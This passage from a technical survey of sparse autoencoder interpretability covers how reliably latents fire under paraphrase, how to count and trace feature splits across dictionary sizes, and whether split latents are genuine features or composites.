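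Both trends disagree with the results of Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowered sensitivity and a higher L0 raised it. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different firings. Suppose that at $k=32$ a latent fires strongly on 10 texts and still fires on 9 of the paraphrases. At $k=128$ it also fires weakly on 10 more texts and keeps 2 of those. Its sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.55, even though its strong firings haven't changed. Tian and colleagues used mainly the strongest firings, so weak ones affected their results less. They also studied much wider dictionaries. Reporting sensitivity separately for strong and weak firings would help.

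Weak firings are easily lost even when the SAE doesn't limit how many latents can fire at once. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a JumpReLU SAE, which has no such limit. Latents just above their thresholds stopped firing in 62% of cases, compared with 1.5% for those far above.

Their repair adds a term to the SAE's training loss. For a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)}\Big[\gamma - \big(a_i(x') - B(x')\big)\Big]_+ ,$$

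where $S(x)$ is the set of latents active on the original, $a_i(x')$ is latent $i$'s score on the paraphrase before selection, and $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cut-off. The bracket counts only when it is positive, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. The SAE therefore pays a penalty whenever a latent that was active on the original fails to beat the runners-up on the paraphrase by at least $\gamma$.

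On 1,712 new text pairs, this repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed reconstruction error. A cruder fix, which forced a wide gap at the cut-off on every input, quadrupled the error and lowered sensitivity. The repair worked less well on other models, raising sensitivity by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

The repaired latents may not track meaning any better. In another comparison, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of unrelated text rose almost as much, from 0.452 to 0.507. Huang and colleagues report that false firings on unrelated text stayed low in a separate check, but judging by these figures, much of the gain seems to have come from latents firing more readily on all text.

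### Removing the usual words, or leaving only the words

A paraphrase often keeps the words most closely tied to a concept. Wang and colleagues removed those words in the backtracking test described earlier, where their chunk SAE did far better than the token-level SAEs. The experiment covered five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and explaining a cause.

For each kind of reasoning, they used 400 passages to choose one latent per SAE and another 100 to test it. They set each latent's detection cut-off so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. A language model then wrote two new versions of every test passage. The first kept the reasoning without the cue words. The second used cue words in text that no longer contained the reasoning, such as "wait" in a sentence that asks someone to wait by the door.

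If $R$ is the share of cue-free passages detected and $F$ the share of cue-only passages wrongly detected, the combined score is

$$G = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}.$$

A latent that never fires or always fires scores 50%. The standard BatchTopK SAE scored 46.6%, and a Temporal SAE, a token-level design trained to give neighbouring tokens similar codes, scored 25.9%. Since $F - R = 1 - 2G$, the BatchTopK latents fired about 7 percentage points more often on the cue words alone than on the reasoning without them, and the Temporal latents fired about 48 points more often. Three versions of a chunk SAE trained to predict both its own chunk and the next one scored between 59% and 64%.

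Yet the Temporal SAE had the highest recall on the original passages. An evaluator who tested only those would have ranked it first.

The test was particularly hard on the token-level SAEs because Wang and colleagues built the cue-only passages around words that had activated those SAEs' latents, and removed the same words from the cue-free passages. The scoring method also affected the results. When they averaged the BatchTopK SAE's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the cut-offs, correct rejections of cue-only backtracking passages rose by 24 points, but recall on the original passages fell by 31.

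### Latents lost when an adjective is added

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents that fire on "shovel" to keep firing when "yellow" comes before it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each. If $A_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $A_k$ the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

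$$\frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}.$$

The miss rate was typically between 20% and 60% in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B. It was higher in later layers, and the first adjective usually increased it the most.

A TopK SAE inevitably loses some latents once every slot is in use, because each new latent displaces an old one. But SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents lost them at similar rates, so this can't be the main explanation. Bolik and colleagues also added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation and found that overlap between directions could switch latents off, but these losses didn't grow in later layers as they did with real adjectives. Absorption also seems an incomplete explanation, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern.

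In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents fired when the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. By the layer where they were lost, most of these latents had scores near zero on the noun, so little of their directions remained there.

These losses are not all failures of recall. Nobody checked whether each lost latent represented something still true of a yellow shovel, and some may have responded to a noun directly after "a". Adding an adjective also moves the noun at least one token later. To measure recall, an evaluator should first select the latents that fire on shovels in many different sentences, then test only those.

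### Finding out why a latent stayed silent

Low sensitivity has at least four possible causes, and each has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The new text misses the concept | Have people rate the silent texts mixed with real activating texts, without knowing which is which | They rate the silent texts as less similar |
| The description is broader than the latent | Generate some texts from the description and others from activating examples | The latent fires much less often on the first group |
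| Other latents took the slots | Look up the latent's score before the TopK selection | The score is positive but ranks below the top $k$ |
| The latent has a real gap | On texts that pass the other checks, run a linear probe for the concept on the original activations | The probe finds the concept, but the latent's score is zero or negative |

The test for a broad description should count how often the latent fires rather than average its activation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generates five texts that should activate a latent and five neutral ones, and accepts the description if the average activation is higher on the first five. A latent that fired on one of those five and on none of the neutral texts would pass, even though its recall would be only 0.2.

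The third test has to distinguish latents that were outranked from latents with negative scores, since both output zero. A TopK SAE usually applies ReLU after choosing the top $k$, so a latent with a negative score outputs zero even if it is selected. A latent with a positive score outputs zero only when other latents take all $k$ places. In a JumpReLU SAE, the equivalent near miss is a positive score below the latent's own threshold.

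Suppose a latent fires on 60 of 100 texts written from its examples. Raters reject 8 of the 40 texts where it doesn't fire, which leaves 92 valid texts and a sensitivity of 0.65. On 12 of the remaining 32, the latent had a positive score but fell outside the top $k$, so a larger $k$ at test time would make it fire and raise sensitivity to 0.78. A probe finds the concept in 15 of the last 20. Those 15 are the latent's real misses, though a more specific latent may cover some of them. In the other five, the model may not have represented the concept at that layer.

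## Counting feature splits and tracing them across dictionary sizes

When a latent misses part of its concept, other latents in the same dictionary may cover the rest. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described an early case involving base64, which encodes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

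Together, the three latents seemed to cover everything the single one had covered. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They decoded each latent's strongest examples and found ordinary text only in those for the third. The language model apparently distinguished base64 that encodes ordinary text from other base64, which nobody had thought to look for. They introduced the term "feature splitting" for this division of one latent into several.

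In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco latent in the smallest split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This example shows that splitting happens, but measuring how common it is requires a rule for what counts as a split.

### Counting the latents that share a letter

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues counted splits with a spelling task in which the concepts are the 26 first letters of words. The test words are single tokens made only of English letters, apart from an optional leading space. Each prompt gives a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and the model must give its first letter, D. The evaluator records the activation at "dog", before the model answers.

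Besides its reliable labels, this task has the advantage that Gemma-2-2B is good at naming first letters, so a missing latent is unlikely to mean that the model lacks the information. Chanin and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each letter, the count works as follows:

1. Rank the latents by the size of their weights in an L1-penalised logistic regression.
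2. Fit a new probe on the top latent, then on the top two, and so on up to 15.
3. Record each probe's F1 on words held back from training.
4. Count another latent as part of the split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03.

If $F_1(k)$ is the score with $k$ latents and $\tau$ is the threshold, the number of latents sharing the concept is

$$n = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}\big[F_1(k+1) - F_1(k) > \tau\big].$$

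In one dictionary, the F1 for the letter L rose by about 0.08 when the probe gained a second latent and by less than 0.01 at every later step, so L counts as two latents. In the strongest examples, one fired on tokens starting with a lower-case l and the other on tokens starting with a capital L. The F1 for N hardly changed as $k$ grew, so N had a single latent.

Across the dictionaries, letters had more splits on average when L0 was lower. The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. If a dictionary has one latent for punctuation and another for commas, both fire on every comma. A single latent that combines both directions can represent the comma with one firing. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove for a simplified pair of latents that both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit favour combining the directions.

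However, some of the trend may come from how splits are counted. First-letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, which leaves more cases for a second latent to detect.

An experiment on artificial data found more splitting with a weaker sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of increasing width on small networks that had learned a few simple logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features was limited. With a moderate L1 penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, the number kept growing across all the widths tested, and the paper attributes this growth to splitting.

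The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the artificial test estimated the total number of features in use, while the first-letter test counted how many latents one concept needed. A weak penalty may let an SAE use many unnecessary latents, and a strong one may make it merge general and specific directions. Either way, a comparison of split counts across widths should also report L0.

### How the threshold changes the count

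Chanin and colleagues chose 0.03 as the middle of a range, from 0.01 to 0.05, in which they say any threshold works well. That is true for the letter L, whose F1 made one large jump and then stopped rising. It isn't true when F1 rises gradually, as in this invented example:

| Latents in the probe | F1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | |
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.020 |
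| 5 | 0.865 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.870 | 0.005 |

At a threshold of 0.03, two rises in F1 are large enough to count, so three latents share the concept. The number of latents is five at a threshold of 0.01 and two at 0.05. The evaluator also has to decide whether to stop at the first small rise, because a later latent can still raise F1 by more than the threshold. Publishing the whole F1 curve lets readers apply their own rule.

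### Splits that the count misses

The count tends to miss rare subtypes. Suppose several latents divide a concept between them, none of them ever fires wrongly, and the last one to enter the probe covers a share $s$ of the cases. Adding it raises F1 from $2(1-s)/(2-s)$ to 1, a rise of

$$\frac{s}{2-s}.$$

This exceeds 0.03 only if $s$ is above about 5.8%. In the passage with 50 commas, 40 full stops and 10 question marks, the question-mark latent would raise F1 by 0.053 and count as part of the split. A semicolon latent covering 3% of the punctuation would not count, even if it detected semicolons perfectly. A very uneven split can therefore look like no split. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch subtypes down to about 2%, but also more small rises caused by noise.

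The count also misses redundant latents. If two latents fire on the same tokens, the second adds nothing to the probe, so the count stays at one.

F1 can also rise without a split. If the best latent for L also fires on words starting with I, adding a latent that fires only on words starting with I would improve the probe, because the probe can give it a negative weight and cancel the mistakes. The sign of each weight and the text each latent fires on are therefore worth checking before calling the group a split. The count alone also doesn't show whether the main latent fails to fire on unusual words starting with L. Detecting those failures requires a test for absorption.

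Finally, the count describes only one dictionary. A count of two for the letter L shows that two latents share the concept, but not that one latent covered it in a narrower dictionary. The evaluator has to run the same count on the narrower dictionary to show that.

### Matching latents by direction

Labelled counts can only find splits in concepts on a list. To trace splits through a whole dictionary, evaluators usually match latents by their decoder directions. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the wide dictionary and $d'_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the narrow one, the closest match for $i$ has similarity

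$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If several latents in the wide dictionary have the same closest match in the narrow one, they may be splits of that narrow latent. The search has to run from wide to narrow, because finding the closest wide latent to each narrow one would return only one child per parent.

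In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) matched latents this way in SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole scientific abstract. Some latents recurred across dictionaries with almost the same direction, firing pattern and description. Others covered only part of what their closest match covered, and a few had little in common with it. The closest matches were less similar in larger dictionaries, but larger dictionaries also allowed more latents to fire, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.

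*Gemma Scope* includes a set of SAEs made for studying how features split as dictionaries grow. Their widths double at each step from about 16,000 to about 524,000, with the same sparsity penalties at each width. In one series of GPT-2 dictionaries trained with a constant penalty, L0 still rose from 35 at the smallest width to 44 at the largest.

The split punctuation dictionary from earlier, whose comma, full-stop and question-mark latents have the directions $p+c$, $p+s$ and $p+q$, shows how a match by direction can fail. Suppose $p$, $c$, $s$ and $q$ are equally long and at right angles, and a narrower dictionary has a single punctuation latent that fires at constant strength. The direction that minimises its squared error is the average of the vectors it has to rebuild, weighted by how often each occurs:

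$$p + 0.5c + 0.4s + 0.1q.$$

The parent latent has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the comma latent, 0.83 with the full-stop latent and 0.65 with the question-mark latent. An evaluator who required a similarity of at least 0.7 would find the first two children but miss the question-mark latent, the rarest of the three.

Real splits can have a similar geometry. Commenting on their work with GPT-2 dictionaries in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents split into latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. The larger dictionary also had latents that fired on several days, so the split did not simply replace one latent with seven.

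### Matching latents by firing pattern

Bricken and colleagues matched latents by their activations instead. Ordinary cosine similarity between activations would miss rare children. For example, if the narrow punctuation latent and the wide question-mark latent both fire at constant strength, their activations have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 over the passage, because the narrow latent also fires on 90 tokens where the question-mark latent does not.

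Their measure avoids this by looking only at the tokens where one of the latents fires. Let $T_i$ be the tokens on which latent $i$ fires, and let $\cos_{T_i}$ be the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations on those tokens alone. The score is

$$M(i,j) = \max\big\{\cos_{T_i}(z_i, z_j),\ \cos_{T_j}(z_i, z_j)\big\}.$$

Both latents fire at constant strength on the 10 question marks, so the score is 1. But the same rule would give a score of 1 to any rare latent paired with one that fires steadily on every token, so high scores for very active latents mean little.

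Bricken and colleagues linked two latents if their score was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram small enough to read. Starting from three latents for technical writing in the smallest dictionary, they found narrower versions in the larger ones. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose had counterparts for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra. Some narrow latents split and then partly merged with others, so the links did not form a tree.

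Comparing directions takes much less computation than comparing activations, and the two methods often agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared them on GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Among pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variation in the other. This result doesn't show that the methods agree for pairs with less similar directions, which could easily include a rare child and its parent.

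### Inserting latents into a narrower dictionary

A match by direction doesn't show whether a wide latent adds anything new. Stitching tests this by inserting the latent into the narrower SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If $A$ is the set of narrow latents kept and $B$ is the set of wide latents inserted, the combined reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j \in A} z'_j d'_j + \sum_{i \in B} z_i d_i,$$

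where $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets. Leask and colleagues found these offsets nearly identical, so any change in error comes almost entirely from the latents.

Suppose an inserted latent contributes the vector $v = z_i d_i$ on some token, and the narrow SAE's error there is $e$. The squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - v\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot e.$$

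If $v$ consists entirely of information missing from the narrow SAE's reconstruction, adding it lowers the error, and Leask and colleagues call the latent novel. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs all of $v$, adding it again makes the reconstruction overshoot and raises the error. They call these latents reconstruction latents, which can replace similar latents in the narrow SAE but can't usefully be added to them.

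Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Bussmann and Leask classified latents by direction. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every narrow latent was below 0.7. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it has a simple justification. Suppose $v$ has one part along the direction of a narrow latent, which the narrow SAE reconstructs fully, and a perpendicular part, which it misses completely. By the formula above, the error falls only if the missing part is longer than the duplicated part, which happens when the cosine similarity is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

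The question-mark latent doesn't meet these conditions, so it would wrongly count as novel with a similarity of 0.65. Adding it to the narrow SAE raises the squared error on a question mark from 1.22 to 1.42 times the squared length of $p$. This increase correctly indicates that the narrow SAE's reconstruction already includes most of the latent's contribution.

The best threshold also differs between models. Leask and colleagues set it at 0.4 for two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. The threshold may be lower because several narrow latents can together reproduce a wide one. An equal mix of four existing directions at right angles to each other has a similarity of only 0.5 to each, although it contains nothing new. Evaluators should therefore use the change in error to set the threshold for each pair of dictionaries.

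### How much of a wider dictionary is new

When Bussmann and Leask added each latent from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768, they got the following results:

| Similarity to the closest narrow latent | Latents that lowered the error | Latents that raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The threshold predicted the direction of the change for 80% of the latents. Most of its mistakes were on latents that lowered the error despite having a close match.

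Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel by direction and 59% were novel by change in error. Bussmann and Leask's overall figure for larger dictionaries is lower, about 35%, with the other 65% resembling latents in the smaller dictionary. "About a third" is a reasonable summary of their results by direction, but the share depends on the pair of dictionaries and the test.

One of the new latents fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrow dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, concerns words such as "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrow SAE's error was 0.589 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.293 for the wide SAE. This suggests that the narrow dictionary was missing something. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

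Dictionaries also differ between training runs, so some latents would look new even if the width had not changed. Leask and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. About 6% had no such match, compared with 43% in the doubled dictionary.

The same control may give a very different result for other SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. Their latents were less similar on average when the dictionaries were wider or had more active latents, and more similar after longer training. The control for a split study should therefore be a second dictionary as wide as the wide one, with different starting weights but the same L0 and training time.

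That paper also matched latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes total similarity. The average similarity was only slightly lower than when each latent could take its closest match. One-to-one matching works well for the control but not for tracing splits, because each narrow latent can have only one child.

### Latents with several parents

To replace reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked each narrow latent to every wide latent whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold. They then swapped each connected group as a unit, removing its narrow latents and inserting its wide ones. The swaps almost always lowered L0, though most raised the error. This fits the idea that the wide latents represent similar information with fewer firings.

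In some groups, one narrow latent had several wide children, as in an ordinary split. In others, a wide latent had more than one narrow parent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wide dictionary can have nine latents, one for each colour-shape combination, so a blue square activates only one.

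This makes counts of children misleading. Each colour has three children and so does each shape, which makes 18 links to only nine wide latents. Reporting that each parent splits into three would be correct, but it would hide that every child combines two concepts. Also reporting the number of parents per child would show this.

### Why similar directions are not enough

Latents with similar directions often represent related concepts rather than parts of the same concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite farther away. Alcatraz is not a kind of bridge, so its latent did not split from the bridge latent, even though their directions are close.

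Latents can also have similar directions because they affect the model's predictions in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues give the example of several latents for full stops in different contexts. All of them would make a space and a capital letter more likely next, so their directions would tend to be similar.

The same doubt applies to measurements within a single dictionary. Jin and colleagues treat a latent's closest neighbour as a possible duplicate, reasoning that distinct features tend to have nearly perpendicular directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) also compares latents with their closest neighbours, but gives splitting as only one possible explanation for the high similarities in its new SAE design. Another is that the SAE assigns more latents to directions that strongly influence the model's output.

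Direction alone can't establish whether a feature has split, because the similarity between children varies even among clean splits. In the formal model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), all children have the same direction as the parent and differ only in when they fire. In the punctuation example, two children such as $p+c$ and $p+s$ have a similarity of only 0.5.

### Using co-activation to identify a split

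The formal model suggests a better test. If a parent has activation $z$, each child $i$ has activation $z$ on its own set of inputs, $A_i$, and is silent elsewhere. These sets don't overlap, and together they include every input. It follows that the children's average squared activations add up to the parent's:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[z^2\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^2\big].$$

Real latents won't match this exactly, but an evaluator can run both dictionaries on the same text and check that each child fires almost only where the parent fires, that the children together cover most of the parent's firings, and that two children rarely fire on the same token. The last check distinguishes an ordinary split from two other possibilities.

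| Wide latents compared with a narrow latent | Do they fire inside its territory? | Do they fire together? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, full-stop and question-mark latents | Yes | Rarely | A split into alternatives |
| Two nearly identical punctuation latents | Yes | Almost always, in fixed proportions | Redundant latents |
| Red, green and blue latents inside a colour latent | Yes | Often, in varying proportions | Parts of a continuous space |
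| An Alcatraz latent near a bridge latent | Mostly no | Not relevant | A related concept |

A reader commenting on Bussmann and Leask's work suggested that if the child features often occur in mixtures, they may be the corners of a continuous space, as red, green and blue are for colour. If they almost never occur together, they are more likely to be separate members of a category.

O'Neill and colleagues used co-activation to find families of latents within one dictionary, in which a general parent fires alongside more specific children. They divided the number of texts on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire by the number on which $i$ fires:

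$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{\#\{i \text{ and } j \text{ fire}\}}{\#\{i \text{ fires}\}}.$$

The denominator matters because a parent may fire every time its child does but often fire without that child. In the astronomy dictionaries, parents typically fired with their children 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another. In the computer-science dictionaries, the typical ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5.

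In these families, the general latent still exists beside the specific ones, so they are not strictly splits. After a clean split, the wide dictionary has no general latent, so the evaluator has to compare the children with the parent in the narrow dictionary. The counts also depend on the unit of text. O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs encoded whole abstracts, where two subtopics can easily appear together. Token-level SAEs need token-level counts, because comma and full-stop latents never fire on the same token but would both fire on almost every abstract.

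### Breaking directions into parts

Leask and colleagues also looked for the shared parts of latents without matching two dictionaries. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild the decoder directions of the first. Each direction $d_i$ becomes a combination of a few meta-latents with directions $u_m$:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_m a_{im} u_m.$$

In the punctuation example, a good meta-SAE could reconstruct $p+c$, $p+s$ and $p+q$ from a shared meta-latent for $p$ and a separate one for each mark. The latents that use the shared meta-latent are then candidates for a split of punctuation. This could work even without a narrow dictionary.

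The experiment used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to decompose the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Only some of these are broader categories that include Einstein, so two latents that share a meta-latent don't always come from splitting the same concept. The latent for the Android operating system, for instance, included a meta-latent for Californian cities.

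To test the breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers came from random latents, so a single clue such as "sport" would often be enough. The test therefore shows that the meta-latents contain relevant information, but not that they describe a latent completely. They explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

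The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries combine directions that narrower dictionaries already contain. But a meta-SAE is still an SAE, so it can also split a shared direction or miss it.

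A later method, *MetaSAEs* (2026), trains the two SAEs together and penalises latents that are easy to break into parts. In its published examples, an ordinary SAE had one latent for both food cookies and browser cookies, and another for "too" meaning either "excessively" or "also". The jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. A tool that matched latents by direction could report both changes as splits, although each original latent had mixed two meanings of a word. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so a split is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

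## Judging whether a split is useful or an artefact

A split shows that two dictionaries divide a concept differently, but it doesn't show which division is closer to the model's real features. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the model has many specific features packed closely together, and that a narrow dictionary represents several of them with one latent. If so, widening the dictionary brings it closer to the model's real features.

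Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that many fine-grained latents are composites, each representing a combination of the model's features. Suppose the model has separate directions for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing. When "the" appears in a mathematics paper, two of these directions are active, but a single latent for "the" in mathematical prose can represent both, so one latent fires instead of two. A wider dictionary also has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in writing about topology, so latents seem to split as the dictionary grows. If so, the splits come from the sparsity objective. They can also reduce coverage, because a latent for a common combination may lower the training loss more than a latent for a rare feature would.

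*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested this idea on artificial data. Each example combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, much as an object has a colour and a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the four pairs instead of the four features. No feature appeared alone, so the pairs were arguably the natural units, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. But even when 75% of the examples contained a single feature, the SAEs didn't reliably find the features. The test still favoured learning pairs, because there were only as many pairs as features. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 100 latents to learn every pair but only 20 to learn the features.

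### What each reading predicts

| Test | If the fine latents are the model's features | If they are composites |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Where a fine latent fires, one broad latent fires in the narrower dictionary | Where a fine latent fires, latents for its parts fire together in the narrower dictionary, and each part also fires elsewhere with other partners |
| Causal effect | Each fine latent changes the output in ways that its supposed parts do not | Its effect is close to the combined effect of its parts |
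| Decomposition | Its direction has a component that other latents don't share | Its direction is close to a sum of a few directions that other latents also use |

Testing whether a latent's direction decomposes into others helps more in choosing between the two readings than testing whether sibling latents fire together, since both readings predict that siblings rarely will. Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. The meta-SAE results of Leask and colleagues suggest that split latents are composites, but Shi and colleagues note that this work included no interventions on the model.

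Causal tests need a suitable measure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that if the output changes linearly with the activation, a common measure of causal similarity is the product of two factors:

$$s_{\text{causal}}(i,j) = \rho(i,j)\cdot\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j).$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over all tokens, and $J$ is the matrix that converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. Siblings that never fire together have $\rho = 0$, so their causal similarity is zero even if they have identical effects. To find out whether siblings have different effects, an evaluator should compare only the second factor, for example by adding each direction to the same activations and comparing the resulting changes in the output.

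### Sparsity and description length in a small example

The sparsity objective can favour a composite latent even when the model has two separate features. Suppose features A and B are each either on or off. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both features are on. Another has three latents, one for A only, one for B only, and one for both, so at most one fires at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

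If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of tokens with each feature and $p_{AB}$ is the share with both, L0 is $p_A + p_B$ with two latents, one per feature, and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ with three, for A alone, B alone and both together. Splitting therefore lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together. It also lowers an L1 penalty. If the directions for A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for representing both is 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with the combined one.

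Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary with the minimum description length instead. Description length is the average number of bits needed to send the latents' activations to someone who already has the decoder. A latent that fires with probability $p$ and always at the same strength needs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

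bits per token. The two dictionaries need

$$\text{DL}_2 = H(p_A) + H(p_B),$$

$$\text{DL}_3 = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}).$$

The table gives the results when A and B each occur on 10% of tokens.

| Tokens with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | Rejects the split |
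| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 | Rejects the split |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 | Accepts the split |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 | Accepts the split |

Giving the combination of A and B its own latent lowers L0 in every row, but it reduces description length only once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times as often as chance would predict.

The criterion depends on counting the bits for each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four states, so encoding all the latents together would take the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify the separate count by arguing that people need to be able to understand each latent on its own. This requirement is reasonable, but it makes description length a measure of how convenient a dictionary is for readers, not of which features the model has.

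The criterion can also favour a dictionary that lacks a general concept. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and 5% concern birds. An animal latent and a bird latent that both fire on birds need 0.755 bits per token, while separate latents for birds and for other animals need only 0.573. The second dictionary therefore scores better, although it has no latent for animals in general. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in a tree, so that the bird latent is encoded only when the animal latent is active. This takes 0.569 bits and keeps the general latent, but an ordinary SAE has no such tree.

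Ayonrinde and colleagues use a rough upper limit of $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits per token for a whole dictionary, where $B$ is the number of bits per activation and $D$ is the width. A GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the original activation vector. Splitting could in principle continue until every possible text of 128 tokens had its own latent, which would bring L0 down to 1. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs. They tried the criterion in practice only on images of handwritten digits, where latents for pen strokes gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole digits or tiny fragments.

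### Over-splitting and occlusion in GPT-2

A better test would compare the split with features known to work in a real model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a set of such features for one task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt is an incomplete sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object's name (Mary), the subject's name (John), and which of the two comes first.

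Makelov and colleagues made a supervised dictionary by averaging. The vector for attribute $a$ having value $v$ is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{a=v} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid a = v] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

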